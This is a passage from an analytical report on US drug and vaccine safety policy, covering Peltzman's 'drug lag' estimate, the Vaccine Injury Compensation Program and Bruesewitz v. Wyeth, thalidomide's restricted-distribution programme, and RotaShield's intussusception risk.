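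3. **The FDA gained control over human trials.** Before testing a drug in people, a company had to submit its animal results, its plans and the names of its investigators. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that investigators obtain patients' consent, although doctors could omit this if they judged it not feasible or contrary to the patient's interests.
4. **Companies had to report harms.** They had to tell the FDA immediately about alarming side effects in a trial, and to keep records and report on approved drugs. Advertisements had to summarise side effects as well as benefits.

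The new trial rules most directly addressed what had gone wrong in the United States, because they would have brought to light Merrell's distribution of thalidomide to 1,000 doctors. The law also ended automatic approval, so public safety no longer depended on a reviewer finding an objection every 60 days. Its main novelty was requiring proof of effectiveness, but that requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was a very effective sedative.

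The requirement still made sense as a safety measure, because under the old law the FDA had to review evidence of harm without equally good evidence of benefit to weigh against it.

### Peltzman and the "drug lag"

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962, and critics complained of a "drug lag". In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) estimated what the amendments had cost patients. He focused on new chemical entities, drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had marketed before.

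Peltzman estimated how many new chemical entities companies would have introduced without the law, using the equation *n = a + bX + cP − kN*. *n* is the number introduced in a year, *X* and *P* are measures of earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, and *N* is the number already introduced. Companies have more reason to develop drugs when the market is growing, and less when many drugs already exist. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the equation explained 80 percent of the variation in *n*. It predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, but companies introduced only 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 a year to the law.

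The loss mattered only if the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon a useless drug within four years. But the new chemical entities introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their markets both one year and four years after introduction.

Peltzman then estimated the law's effect on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He found that the law reduced the surplus from each year's new drugs by about $42 million a year. Continuing indefinitely and discounted at 10 percent, that loss has a present value of $420 million. After adjusting for waste and for how long drugs stay useful, he put the cost at $300 million to $400 million annually. He also allowed for higher prices and for savings on ineffective drugs, and compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10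 percent on prescriptions.

| Peltzman's measure | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities per year | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Other new drugs per year, mostly combinations | 297.9 | 94.4 |
| Annual consumer surplus from one year's new chemical entities | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |
| New chemical entities of doubtful effectiveness or value, from American Medical Association reviews | 16 of 80 (20%) | 9 of 94 (10%) |

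The last row suggests that quality did improve. Peltzman considered the evidence too weak because a difference this large had about a 7 percent probability of arising by chance. He also left out waste on combination drugs, which the medical association had criticised extensively, so the law may have saved patients more than he counted.

His assumption about learning is a more serious weakness where safety is concerned. Thalidomide was on sale for just over four years and sold very well until the end, because few people had connected it with the deformities. Peltzman's method would have counted those sales as evidence of benefit. He acknowledged that this analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, but reported that the law's estimated net cost was larger in a longer study that included them.

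The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had remained stable, and later that researchers were running out of opportunities. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies more cautious, and would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas reviewed this debate in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They doubted the FDA's first reply because most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline. But they objected that Peltzman had attributed the entire unexplained fall to regulation, when scientific changes and new caution could account for some of it.

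Comparison with Britain partly tests whether regulation caused the American decline, because a worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. Thalidomide had harmed far more children in Britain, so caution after the disaster should have been at least as strong there. American regulation therefore probably caused a substantial part of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

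Milton Friedman, another economist, publicised Peltzman's findings in Newsweek in 1973 (Reason's *Spotlight* (1976)). He argued that officials have a stronger motive to delay a good drug than to risk approving a bad one, because the public can see the victims of a bad drug but rarely learns who died waiting for a good one. President Kennedy had given Kelsey a national award for her part in keeping thalidomide off the market. Her delay was clearly right, but it happened under the old law, so it cannot count as a benefit of the 1962 amendments. Peltzman's estimate covers the amendments as a whole and does not separate the harm from requiring proof of effectiveness from the harm from slower reviews or stricter trials.

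## Compensation for vaccine injuries since 1986

The drug law of 1962 made it harder to sell a dangerous product but did nothing for people injured by an approved one. Congress addressed that problem for vaccines in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault fund, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. The Act deals mainly with the risk that remains when a vaccine is made correctly, not with manufacturing failures like Cutter's.

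### Swine flu and whooping cough

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that seemed to be related to the deadly 1918 strain. The government decided to vaccinate the whole population, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who refused to supply vaccine without protection from liability. President Gerald Ford then signed a law that let people injured by the vaccine sue only the federal government, as *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* (2025) recounts.

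About 40 million people received the vaccine. Some 450 of them, or roughly 1 in 90,000, developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. A few would have developed it anyway. A risk that small would have been easy to accept during a severe epidemic, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, and officials stopped the programme in December.

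The next dispute concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents claimed that its whooping cough component had caused seizures and permanent brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's later account, people filed nine product-liability suits over DTP between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Manufacturers had known since the Gottsdanker case that they could be held liable without being negligent. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales. Prices rose sharply, and production problems at Lederle in 1984 led to shortages.

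Later research cast strong doubt on the link between the vaccine and permanent brain damage, and traced some of the children's illnesses to a genetic form of epilepsy. The lawsuits may therefore have driven firms out of the market over an injury that the vaccine rarely or never caused. But Congress could not wait for that research, because the country might have been left without the vaccine if another manufacturer had quit.

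### How a claim works

An injured person, or the parent of an injured child, files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. The claimant normally has three years from the first symptom to file. The injury must have lasted more than six months, led to surgery in hospital or caused death.

Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, examine the patient's records. The Justice Department then files a report stating the government's position (Congressional Research Service, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, 2026). If the government accepts that the vaccine caused the injury, only the amount of compensation remains to be settled. Otherwise the case goes to one of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges.

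The easiest way to prove that a vaccine caused an injury is through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each and the period within which the first symptom must appear. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within 4 hours, and encephalopathy, a brain disorder, within 72 hours, according to *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026). If a claimant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else was the more likely cause.

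Claimants whose injuries are not on the table, or began outside the listed period, must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them. *Althen*, a 2005 appeals court ruling, requires them to present a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in their own case, and timing consistent with the vaccine being the cause. The Congressional Research Service considers this much easier than an ordinary lawsuit, where they would also have to prove the manufacturer was at fault.

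Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If the injured person died, the estate receives $250,000. Congress has not raised either figure since 1986, although consumer prices have roughly tripled. The fund pays lawyers separately, and they may not charge their clients. It pays them even when a claim fails, if the claim was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis.

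A tax on vaccines pays for the compensation. The rate is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents (HRSA, 2025), so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) dose is $2.25.

Either side can appeal, first to the Court of Federal Claims and then to a higher court. Afterwards the claimant must choose between accepting the judgment and rejecting it to sue the manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), claimants may also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days.

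### What the programme has paid

Claimants had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 ended in compensation and 13,360 in dismissal. Claimants had received about $5.0 billion, and lawyers another $650 million.

These totals make the programme look stricter than it now is. It dismissed 4,342 petitions in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years alone, most of which blamed vaccines for autism. Special masters had heard test cases on that theory and rejected it. Among petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that have been decided, 74 percent succeeded:

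| Vaccine named first in the petition | Doses distributed, 2006–2024 | Compensated | Dismissed | Awards per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 2,714 million | 8,289 | 1,386 | 3.1 |
| Tdap (tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough booster) | 407 million | 1,038 | 220 | 2.6 |
| HPV (human papillomavirus) | 177 million | 223 | 669 | 1.3 |
| MMR | 147 million | 169 | 178 | 1.2 |
| All vaccines | 5,652 million | 11,050 | 3,920 | 2.0 |

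HRSA's counts come to nearly two awards per million doses, although the agency describes this record as about one per million. Neither figure measures how often vaccines cause injury, because some injured people never file a claim and 59 percent of these awards were settlements, in which neither the government nor the court concluded that the vaccine was responsible.

Congress designed the programme for children, but it now mostly pays adults. According to Pearlman (2025), *Report from the Department of Justice*, adults accounted for 94 percent of the petitions filed between June 2024 and November 2025. The main reason is that in 2005 the programme began covering influenza vaccine, which millions of adults receive every year. Many recent claims concern shoulder injuries from a badly placed needle. These are usually less serious than the childhood brain injuries that dominated early claims,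 and the average award fell from about $926,000 in fiscal year 2000 to $138,000 in 2025.

From 2006 to 2024 the programme paid about $3.7 billion, including legal fees, or roughly 66 cents for each dose distributed.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

The Act left some doubt about whether people could still sue over a vaccine's design after going through the programme. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day and was left with a permanent disability. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after the government removed her seizure disorder from the injury table, and a special master rejected the petition. They then sued Lederle's successor, Wyeth, arguing that the company should have sold a safer whooping cough vaccine.

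The Supreme Court ruled six to two against the Bruesewitz family in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though" the firm had prepared the vaccine properly and given proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, read this to mean that any side effect remaining after proper manufacture and warning counts as unavoidable. He reasoned that a firm can always avoid a side effect by designing a different vaccine, so the Act would give firms very little protection if juries could consider other designs.

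Scalia also pointed out that product liability law traditionally covers defects in manufacture, warnings and design. Congress had mentioned manufacture and warnings but not design, which suggested that the omission was deliberate. A safer vaccine may protect less well, and he thought Congress had left the choice between safety and effectiveness to the FDA rather than juries. Manufacturers had also paid for their protection through the tax on their sales that funded compensation.

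Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued in dissent that the majority's reading made the word "unavoidable" superfluous. Congress could have omitted it, she reasoned, if proper manufacture and warnings were enough to shield a manufacturer from liability. In her view, Congress had taken the word from the 1965 restatement's exception for unavoidably unsafe products, and a manufacturer should have to show in each case that no safer design was feasible.

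She worried more about a "regulatory vacuum". The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, but it does not require the manufacturer to keep looking for a safer one. Many vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition may not push them to improve either. The ruling removed some of the pressure to improve that lawsuits had supplied.

The history of DTP offers some evidence on both sides. During the 1990s the United States replaced it with a purified version, DTaP, that caused fewer fevers and seizures. Manufacturers thus improved the design after 1986, but before courts had settled whether the Act barred design suits. DTaP's protection against whooping cough also fades sooner than DTP's. A jury looking at one injured child would easily see the advantage of DTaP but might overlook the children who later caught whooping cough as a result.

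### Why injured people are owed payment

Vaccination against a contagious disease protects other people as well as the recipient. Once enough people are immune, the disease spreads less easily, so even those who refused the vaccine are safer. Suppose that a vaccine seriously injures 1 child in a million and that a country vaccinates 4 million children a year. About 4 children are seriously injured each year, while millions of people share the protection. Under the reciprocity argument, those who benefit owe the 4 families compensation, even if nobody did anything wrong.

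*Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* summarises several forms of this argument that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, set out in 2008. She described people who escape injury as unintentionally "free-riding on the injured". She also argued that compensation is fair when the state compels vaccination, when an employer requires it of health workers, and when a vaccine is too new for people to give properly informed consent.

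The programme fits this reasoning only in part. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so a tetanus shot protects only the recipient, yet the fund pays for injuries from it. Compulsion might justify paying a schoolchild, but hardly an adult who chose a booster. The tax is charged on each dose, so vaccinated people and their insurers ultimately pay it, while people who refuse every vaccine benefit from others' immunity and contribute nothing. General taxation would fit the reasoning better, and most of the roughly 25 other countries with such schemes use government money.

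Deciding who was injured by a vaccine is harder. Suppose 100 people develop a nerve disorder soon after vaccination, and 60 of them would have developed it anyway. The vaccine harmed the other 40, but doctors usually cannot tell who they are. Each claimant has a 40 percent chance of being one of them, so a court that required proof that the vaccine was the more likely cause would reject all 100 claims. A court that applied a presumption like the one in the injury table would compensate all 100 people. Reciprocity favours the presumption, because the public can bear 60 mistaken payments more easily than 40 injured people can go without help. However, the case for it weakens as the share of claimants the vaccine harmed falls, and disappears if the vaccine does not cause the disorder.

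Delays weaken the programme's claim to fairness because claimants gave up their ordinary right to sue partly in exchange for speed. Congress originally wanted decisions within a year and shortened the limit to 240 days in 1989, but a decision takes two to three years on average. The eight special masters had more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025, or about 425 each, and only Congress can increase the number of special masters.

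Some claimants now use the programme as a step towards suing the manufacturer. Hundreds of people sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, most of them after first filing a petition with the programme. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 such petitions. The chief special master refused to pay his fees for one client, whose symptoms had begun before she was vaccinated. Withdrawn petitions count as dismissals, which partly explains HPV's low success rate in the table above. In 2025 a federal appeal court ruled that people who file a petition too late also lose the right to sue.

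Other critics think the Act protects the industry too well. In 2024 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary the following year, endorsed a bill to restore the right to sue. He argued that immunity had removed an essential incentive to make vaccines safer, according to *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, an article sympathetic to that view. The flat tax supports part of his case, because a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents whether its vaccine injures one recipient in ten thousand or one in ten million. An AI fund on the same model could share this weakness.

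Defenders reply that lawsuits are a poor way to improve safety when juries misjudge causes, as they may have done with DTP. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* adds that vaccines attract more lawsuits than their risks justify, because people tolerate even very rare injuries less readily when the patient was healthy beforehand. The DTP shortage is strong evidence that unlimited liability can threaten supply, but it does not show that manufacturers need complete protection from lawsuits over vaccine design, because Congress could have capped damages or had the government share the cost. Reciprocity does not settle the dispute either, because it requires only that injured people are paid, and some countries pay them and still let them sue.

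The Act treats concealment more severely than residual risk. A manufacturer that followed the FDA's rules normally escapes punitive damages, and courts presume that its warnings were adequate. It loses both protections if it committed fraud during approval or intentionally withheld safety information afterwards. But a claimant is unlikely to find evidence of either without going on to sue.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

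Kennedy called the programme "broken" and "very heartless" in July 2025, and in September he suggested adding symptoms associated with autism to the injury table. In January 2026 he removed members of the commission that advises him on vaccine compensation before their terms ended. *Members removed from federal vaccine injury advisory group* (2026) reported two removals, but *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table*, published by an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy co-founded, reported four.

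The same month, the government stopped recommending that all children receive several vaccines, including those against influenza and rotavirus. A new vaccine normally enters the programme only after the government recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it and the health secretary adds it to the table. American Action Forum warned that unstable recommendations could make the programme's coverage less certain. In March a federal judge suspended the new childhood schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*.

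Also in March, lawyers for the Informed Consent Action Network, a group critical of vaccines, asked Kennedy to expand the table to more than 300 conditions and threatened to sue if he refused. They argued that federal agencies had acknowledged links between vaccines and injuries for years without adding those injuries to the table. Claimants gave up important legal rights in 1986, and the lawyers contended that the government had not kept its side of the bargain.

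American Action Forum objected that such an expansion would separate compensation from evidence of cause. An association in a study may arise by chance, or because doctors diagnose a condition at about the age when children are vaccinated. Compensating families for autism could also be very expensive. If 5,000 families each received the average award from the year 2000, the total would be about $4.6 billion, close to everything claimants have received since the programme began. Large studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism. This is a stronger objection than cost, which alone would be no reason to refuse families if vaccines did cause autism.

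Small changes to the table can have large effects. The government added shoulder injuries in 2017. In January 2021 it issued a rule to remove them, but later cancelled the rule. Petitions jumped from 1,192 to 2,057 in that fiscal year, probably because claimants hurried to file before the removal took effect. Kennedy can change the table by regulation, but opponents can challenge the changes in court. In October 2026 the table still listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. COVID-19 vaccines remained in a separate emergency scheme.

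That month Kennedy opened a clinic at the National Institutes of Health to study people who report illness after vaccination, and his department proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. He said vaccine injury was an "invisible disease" because nobody had done the necessary studies. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told CNN that existing monitoring worked well and had detected a clotting disorder affecting about 1 in 500,000 recipients of one COVID-19 vaccine (KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*). His example is persuasive evidence that monitoring can detect rare, distinctive injuries that appear soon after vaccination. Extra reports from doctors would help less with common conditions, because many vaccinated people develop those by coincidence. Only a comparison with unvaccinated people can show whether the vaccine made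 a difference.

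## Thalidomide's return under restricted distribution, 1998

On 16 July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which had deformed thousands of babies about forty years earlier, for a painful complication of leprosy. The manufacturer, Celgene of New Jersey, could sell it only through restricted distribution, which required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to register and meet set conditions. Everyone involved knew about the birth defects by then, and the agency had to judge whether thalidomide could do more good than harm for a particular group of patients if pregnant women never took it.

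### The evidence of benefit

Some leprosy patients develop erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), an inflammatory reaction with fever, painful skin lumps and sometimes nerve damage. In 1965 a doctor named Jacob Sheskin reported that he had given a leprosy patient thalidomide as a sedative and that the skin lesions cleared within three days.

Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, assessed the later trials in *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* (1998). In a World Health Organization trial, 92 men took week-long courses of thalidomide or aspirin without knowing which they had received. The skin lesions had gone by the eighth day in 75 percent of the thalidomide courses and 25 percent of the aspirin courses. In a trial of 52 patients in Caracas, 92 percent of thalidomide courses brought some improvement, compared with 27 percent of placebo courses. In a Malaysian trial of nine patients who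 needed steroids to control severe ENL, seven cut their steroid dose by 61 to 100 percent within four weeks of starting thalidomide, and all seven relapsed after stopping it.

Thalidomide makes people drowsy, so the doctors may have guessed who was taking it. Woodcock noted 28 reports of drowsiness or dizziness in the Caracas trial. Discounting 28 of the 78 successful thalidomide courses for that reason would still leave a success rate of 59 percent, about twice the placebo rate.

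The alternatives to thalidomide were poor. Long-term steroids have serious side effects. Clofazimine, another leprosy drug, works slowly, turns the skin red, and can cause a fatal inflammation of the bowel. An FDA advisory committee, which heard from a Canadian association of thalidomide victims, voted six to one that thalidomide worked against the skin lesions. The United States had only about 100 new cases of ENL a year.

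Thalidomide soon became much more important as a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. In 1999 doctors at the University of Arkansas reported that 27 of 84 patients with advanced myeloma (32 percent) had responded to it, meaning that an abnormal protein in their blood or urine had fallen by at least a quarter. In 2006 the FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma in combination with dexamethasone, a steroid. In the main trial, which had 207 newly diagnosed patients, about 52 percent of those who took the combination responded, compared with about 36 percent of those who took dexamethasone alone.

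The combination also caused blood clots in the veins. *Thalomid Prescribing Information* gives a rate of 22.5 percent, compared with about 5 percent for dexamethasone alone. Adding thalidomide therefore produced about 16 more responses and 18 more clots per 100 patients. Many patients would still accept that exchange, because myeloma is usually fatal and blood thinners can prevent many clots. But a fall in a protein does not prove that a patient will live longer, and the FDA granted only accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on early signs of benefit.

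Before the FDA approved thalidomide for cancer, most American patients taking the drug were already using it for that purpose. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, and Woodcock had expected the restrictions to limit such prescribing to serious illnesses without good alternatives, a description that often fit myeloma. But in 2017 Celgene, which denied wrongdoing, paid $280 million to settle allegations that it had promoted thalidomide and a related drug, lenalidomide, for unapproved cancer uses.

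### What a patient has to do

Celgene's programme was called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety, or S.T.E.P.S. It was the first use of an FDA rule for drugs that the agency could not safely approve under ordinary conditions. Celgene had to register every patient, unlike Merrell, which had kept poor records of its trials.

Patients first had to find a registered doctor, watch a video about the risks and sign a consent form. They promised not to share the capsules or donate blood or sperm. Men agreed to use condoms with any woman who could become pregnant.

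The rules were much stricter for women who could become pregnant. Under the version of the programme that the FDA had in force in 2013, they had to use two forms of birth control from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it. They needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before their first prescription, then a test every week for the first four weeks and every four weeks after that, or every two weeks if their periods were irregular.

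She also answered a confidential telephone survey each month before her doctor could write the next prescription. A registered pharmacy then gave her at most 28 days' supply, with no automatic refills, so she had to repeat the checks to continue treatment. If she became pregnant, she had to stop taking the drug, and Celgene had to notify the FDA within 24 hours of finding out.

The restrictions were deliberately inconvenient. Woodcock wrote that they "create a sufficient burden to deter any prescribing that is not carefully considered". The FDA planned to inspect the programme within three months of its start, and it could withdraw thalidomide if the restrictions failed.

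A 2007 law gave the FDA broader power to require such a programme, known as a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), when a label alone would not control a drug's risks. S.T.E.P.S. became the Thalomid REMS, Thalomid being the drug's brand name. MotherToBaby (2025), a service that advises on drugs in pregnancy, counted 70 active REMS in June 2025, of which 64 imposed conditions on how the drug was prescribed, dispensed or used.

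### Pregnancies in the United States and Brazil

The best American evidence is *Thalidomide use in the US*, a review of S.T.E.P.S. records from September 1998 to the end of 2004. About 124,000 patients had registered, including roughly 6,000 women and girls who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women and girls had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false. One woman became pregnant during treatment after an initial negative test, stopped taking the drug and miscarried. The other two were pregnant before they received it.

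That is one pregnancy during treatment per 6,000 women at risk, or three if the two earlier pregnancies are included, and no recorded births of affected children. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid*, a trade press report, also reports two pregnancies among patients' partners in the first year. Both couples conceived more than a month after treatment ended, when the drug would have left the patient's body.

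These results are good, but the programme's task was easier than it might appear from the numbers, because about 95 percent of the patients could not become pregnant and many of the others were seriously ill. There was also no comparison group, so it is unknown how many pregnancies would have occurred without the rules.

Insurance records raise doubts about whether everyone followed the distribution rules. Three American databases, covering various years from 2000 to 2020, included 1,920 patients who could become pregnant and had started thalidomide or one of its relatives, lenalidomide or pomalidomide. Only 12 percent had claims for two pregnancy tests before treatment, which the rules by then required. About half of those who received a refill had a claim for a test within a week of the refill. The true figures are probably higher, because some clinics may have tested patients without billing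 an insurer.

Brazil approved thalidomide for ENL in 1965 and had far more leprosy patients than the United States. Doctors identified 33 Brazilian children born between 1969 and 1995 who were affected by the drug. Brazil then tightened its rules, and by 2011 they resembled the American ones. They required registered doctors, pregnancy tests and contraception, and limited supply to 30 days.

*The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* found that, in practice, some health centres dispensed the drug without accreditation, and that the health ministry had never created the national patient register its own rules required. The review's list of cases from 1998 to 2010 includes six affected children and two suspected ones. One mother had taken her husband's tablets. Another, aged 17, had taken tablets prescribed to her mother for myeloma, and gave birth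 to affected twins. The authorities received reports of five more exposed pregnancies between 2015 and 2018.

Researchers cannot calculate a rate from these cases to compare with the American one. The health ministry bought about 104 million tablets between 1998 and 2018, but it had no register to show how many women of childbearing age took them. Brazilian leprosy patients were also more likely than American myeloma patients to be young, so looser control may explain only part of the difference. The sharing of tablets is stronger evidence that looser control mattered, because it shows how the drug reached women whom no doctor had tested or warned.

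In *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011) used hospital records to count babies with the kinds of limb defects thalidomide can cause. The rate rose from 1.92 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 to 3.10 in 2000–2008, when the drug was more widely available. If thalidomide had caused the whole increase, it would have harmed about 40 babies among the 352,000 births in the later period.

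Thalidomide probably did not cause the increase in these birth defects. Genetic disorders can produce similar defects, and specialist hospitals had begun to receive more pregnancies in which a scan had already found a problem. When Vianna and colleagues excluded those hospitals, the increase was no longer statistically clear. They also examined 16 babies with these defects. Seven did not match the pattern of defects thalidomide causes, seven had too little information to judge, and two looked like thalidomide cases, although their mothers denied taking the drug.

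### Why the controls could work

Thalidomide was unusually easy to control for such a dangerous drug. Its worst harm was already known, so the FDA could set a precise goal, that no fetus should be exposed, and treat any failure as a reason to tighten the rules. The harm also threatened an identifiable group, so Celgene could concentrate the strictest measures on about one patient in twenty, although the Brazilian cases show that patients' relatives can be at risk too.

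It also helped that thalidomide is a physical product. A pharmacy can dispense 28 capsules and refuse to supply more, and a patient cannot copy them the way someone can copy an AI model's weights.

Thalidomide does most of its damage between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and a pregnancy test usually turns positive after about two weeks. If a woman conceived three days after a negative test, her next four-weekly test would come 25 days after conception, when the dangerous period had already begun. The rules therefore also called for a test whenever a woman missed a period, normally about 14 days after conception. Because this left less than a week to stop the drug, the programme relied on contraception first and used tests mainly to detect pregnancies when contraception failed.

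The restrictions did much less to prevent thalidomide's other harms, so a patient who followed every rule in the programme could still be seriously injured. No comparable test gave reliable early warning of nerve damage, and the label told doctors and patients to watch for the first symptoms. Registration did not prevent blood clots.

### The burden on patients

The programme produced 23 false alarms for every real pregnancy, and each could interrupt a patient's treatment while doctors repeated the test. Even patients who could not become pregnant had to complete forms and surveys, and cancer patients often also had to deal with insurers and travel long distances to a clinic. Some critics in oncology want the FDA to abolish these programmes for oral cancer drugs, arguing that doctors now understand the danger and can manage it themselves.

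In April 2025 the FDA ended the safety programmes meant to prevent birth defects from three drugs that treat high blood pressure in the lungs or the rest of the body. It kept the programmes for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, and in 2026 it approved changes to make their patient guides and pharmacy training consistent.

On 23 November 2026 the FDA told the manufacturers to make all three programmes less burdensome, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). Doctors will be able to let some patients test for pregnancy at home. Patients will no longer complete a survey before starting treatment, and women who cannot become pregnant will no longer repeat one every six months. Pregnancy tests will be as frequent as before, and pharmacies will still need a confirmed negative result before dispensing the drug. The FDA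 set no deadline, and the old rules remain in force until it approves the changes.

This is a sensible compromise. The surveys of women who cannot conceive protect few, if any, babies, while the tests address the danger directly.

### Keeping out generic competitors

Restricted distribution also gave manufacturers a way to obstruct competition. To sell a generic copy, a company must usually show that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original, so it needs samples of the original. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler. But when only registered pharmacies can obtain a drug, the manufacturer can refuse to supply its rival and cite safety as the reason.

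Mylan, a generic drug company, sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that it had tried for years without success to buy samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide from Celgene. Celgene argued that it was entitled to choose its customers and had to prevent fetuses from being exposed to the drugs. The safety concern had some basis, since volunteers in Mylan's tests would take the drugs. But a generic company can exclude anyone who might become pregnant and use the same precautions as the original manufacturer. Celgene settled the case in 2019 for $62 million.

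The 2007 law forbade companies to use a REMS to block or delay generic drugs, but it gave generic companies no effective way to enforce the ban. In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic companies sue a manufacturer that will not sell them enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. A court can order the sale and make the manufacturer pay enough to deter further refusals. If the drug has a restrictive REMS, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation, so the FDA now decides whether the tests are safe, instead of the manufacturer.

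Samples do not guarantee full competition. Generic lenalidomide reached American patients in 2022, but its makers had settled patent disputes by agreeing to limit their sales. *Volume Restrictions and Access to Pharmaceuticals* (2026) warns that such limits can keep prices high and can reduce access if insurers stop covering the original. The share of Medicare drug plans that covered only generic lenalidomide rose from 19.7 percent in 2023 to 82.1 percent in 2025.

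## RotaShield and oral polio vaccine: one risk, different populations

When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998, it had to judge the drug separately for different groups of patients. The same summer it licensed RotaShield, a vaccine Wyeth Laboratories had developed to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Within a year American officials stopped its use because it caused intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The vaccine's balance of benefit and risk depended on where a child lived, because rotavirus killed perhaps 30 American children a year but hundreds of thousands in poorer countries. Countries later split in a similar way over oral polio vaccine, which the United States gave up and many poorer countries kept.

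### How doctors found the risk

Wyeth's trials had contained a hint of the danger. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the CDC, the US public health agency. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated group, but chance could easily explain a difference based on six cases. Wyeth still listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring once the vaccine was in use.

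The warning came from a national database to which doctors, manufacturers and families report suspected vaccine injuries. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the database received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants fell ill within a week of vaccination, usually after the first dose, a pattern that coincidence would not have produced. By early July there were 15 reports. Eight of the infants had needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

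The number of reported cases alone proved little, because CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception by chance in the week after a dose, given the roughly 1.5 million doses administered. But doctors report only some of the injuries they see, so the true number of cases was probably higher. Early data from Minnesota and from Kaiser Permanente, a large California health care provider, also suggested a link. Kaiser's infants had 5.7 times the usual risk in the week after vaccination, although with so few cases the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50.

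On 16 July CDC recommended postponing vaccination until at least November. Waiting would do American children little harm, because the rotavirus season was still months away and better data would arrive before it began. The agency then compared 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 who had not. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. Wyeth recalled RotaShield in October, and the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation for the vaccine.

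A relative risk of 37 sounds alarming, but it applied to a rare condition and lasted only a few days. Estimates of the absolute risk fell as more studies appeared. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarised the evidence that experts reviewed at a workshop in September 2001:

| Evidence | Infants vaccinated per extra case |
|---|---|
| CDC's initial estimate | 2,500 to 5,000 |
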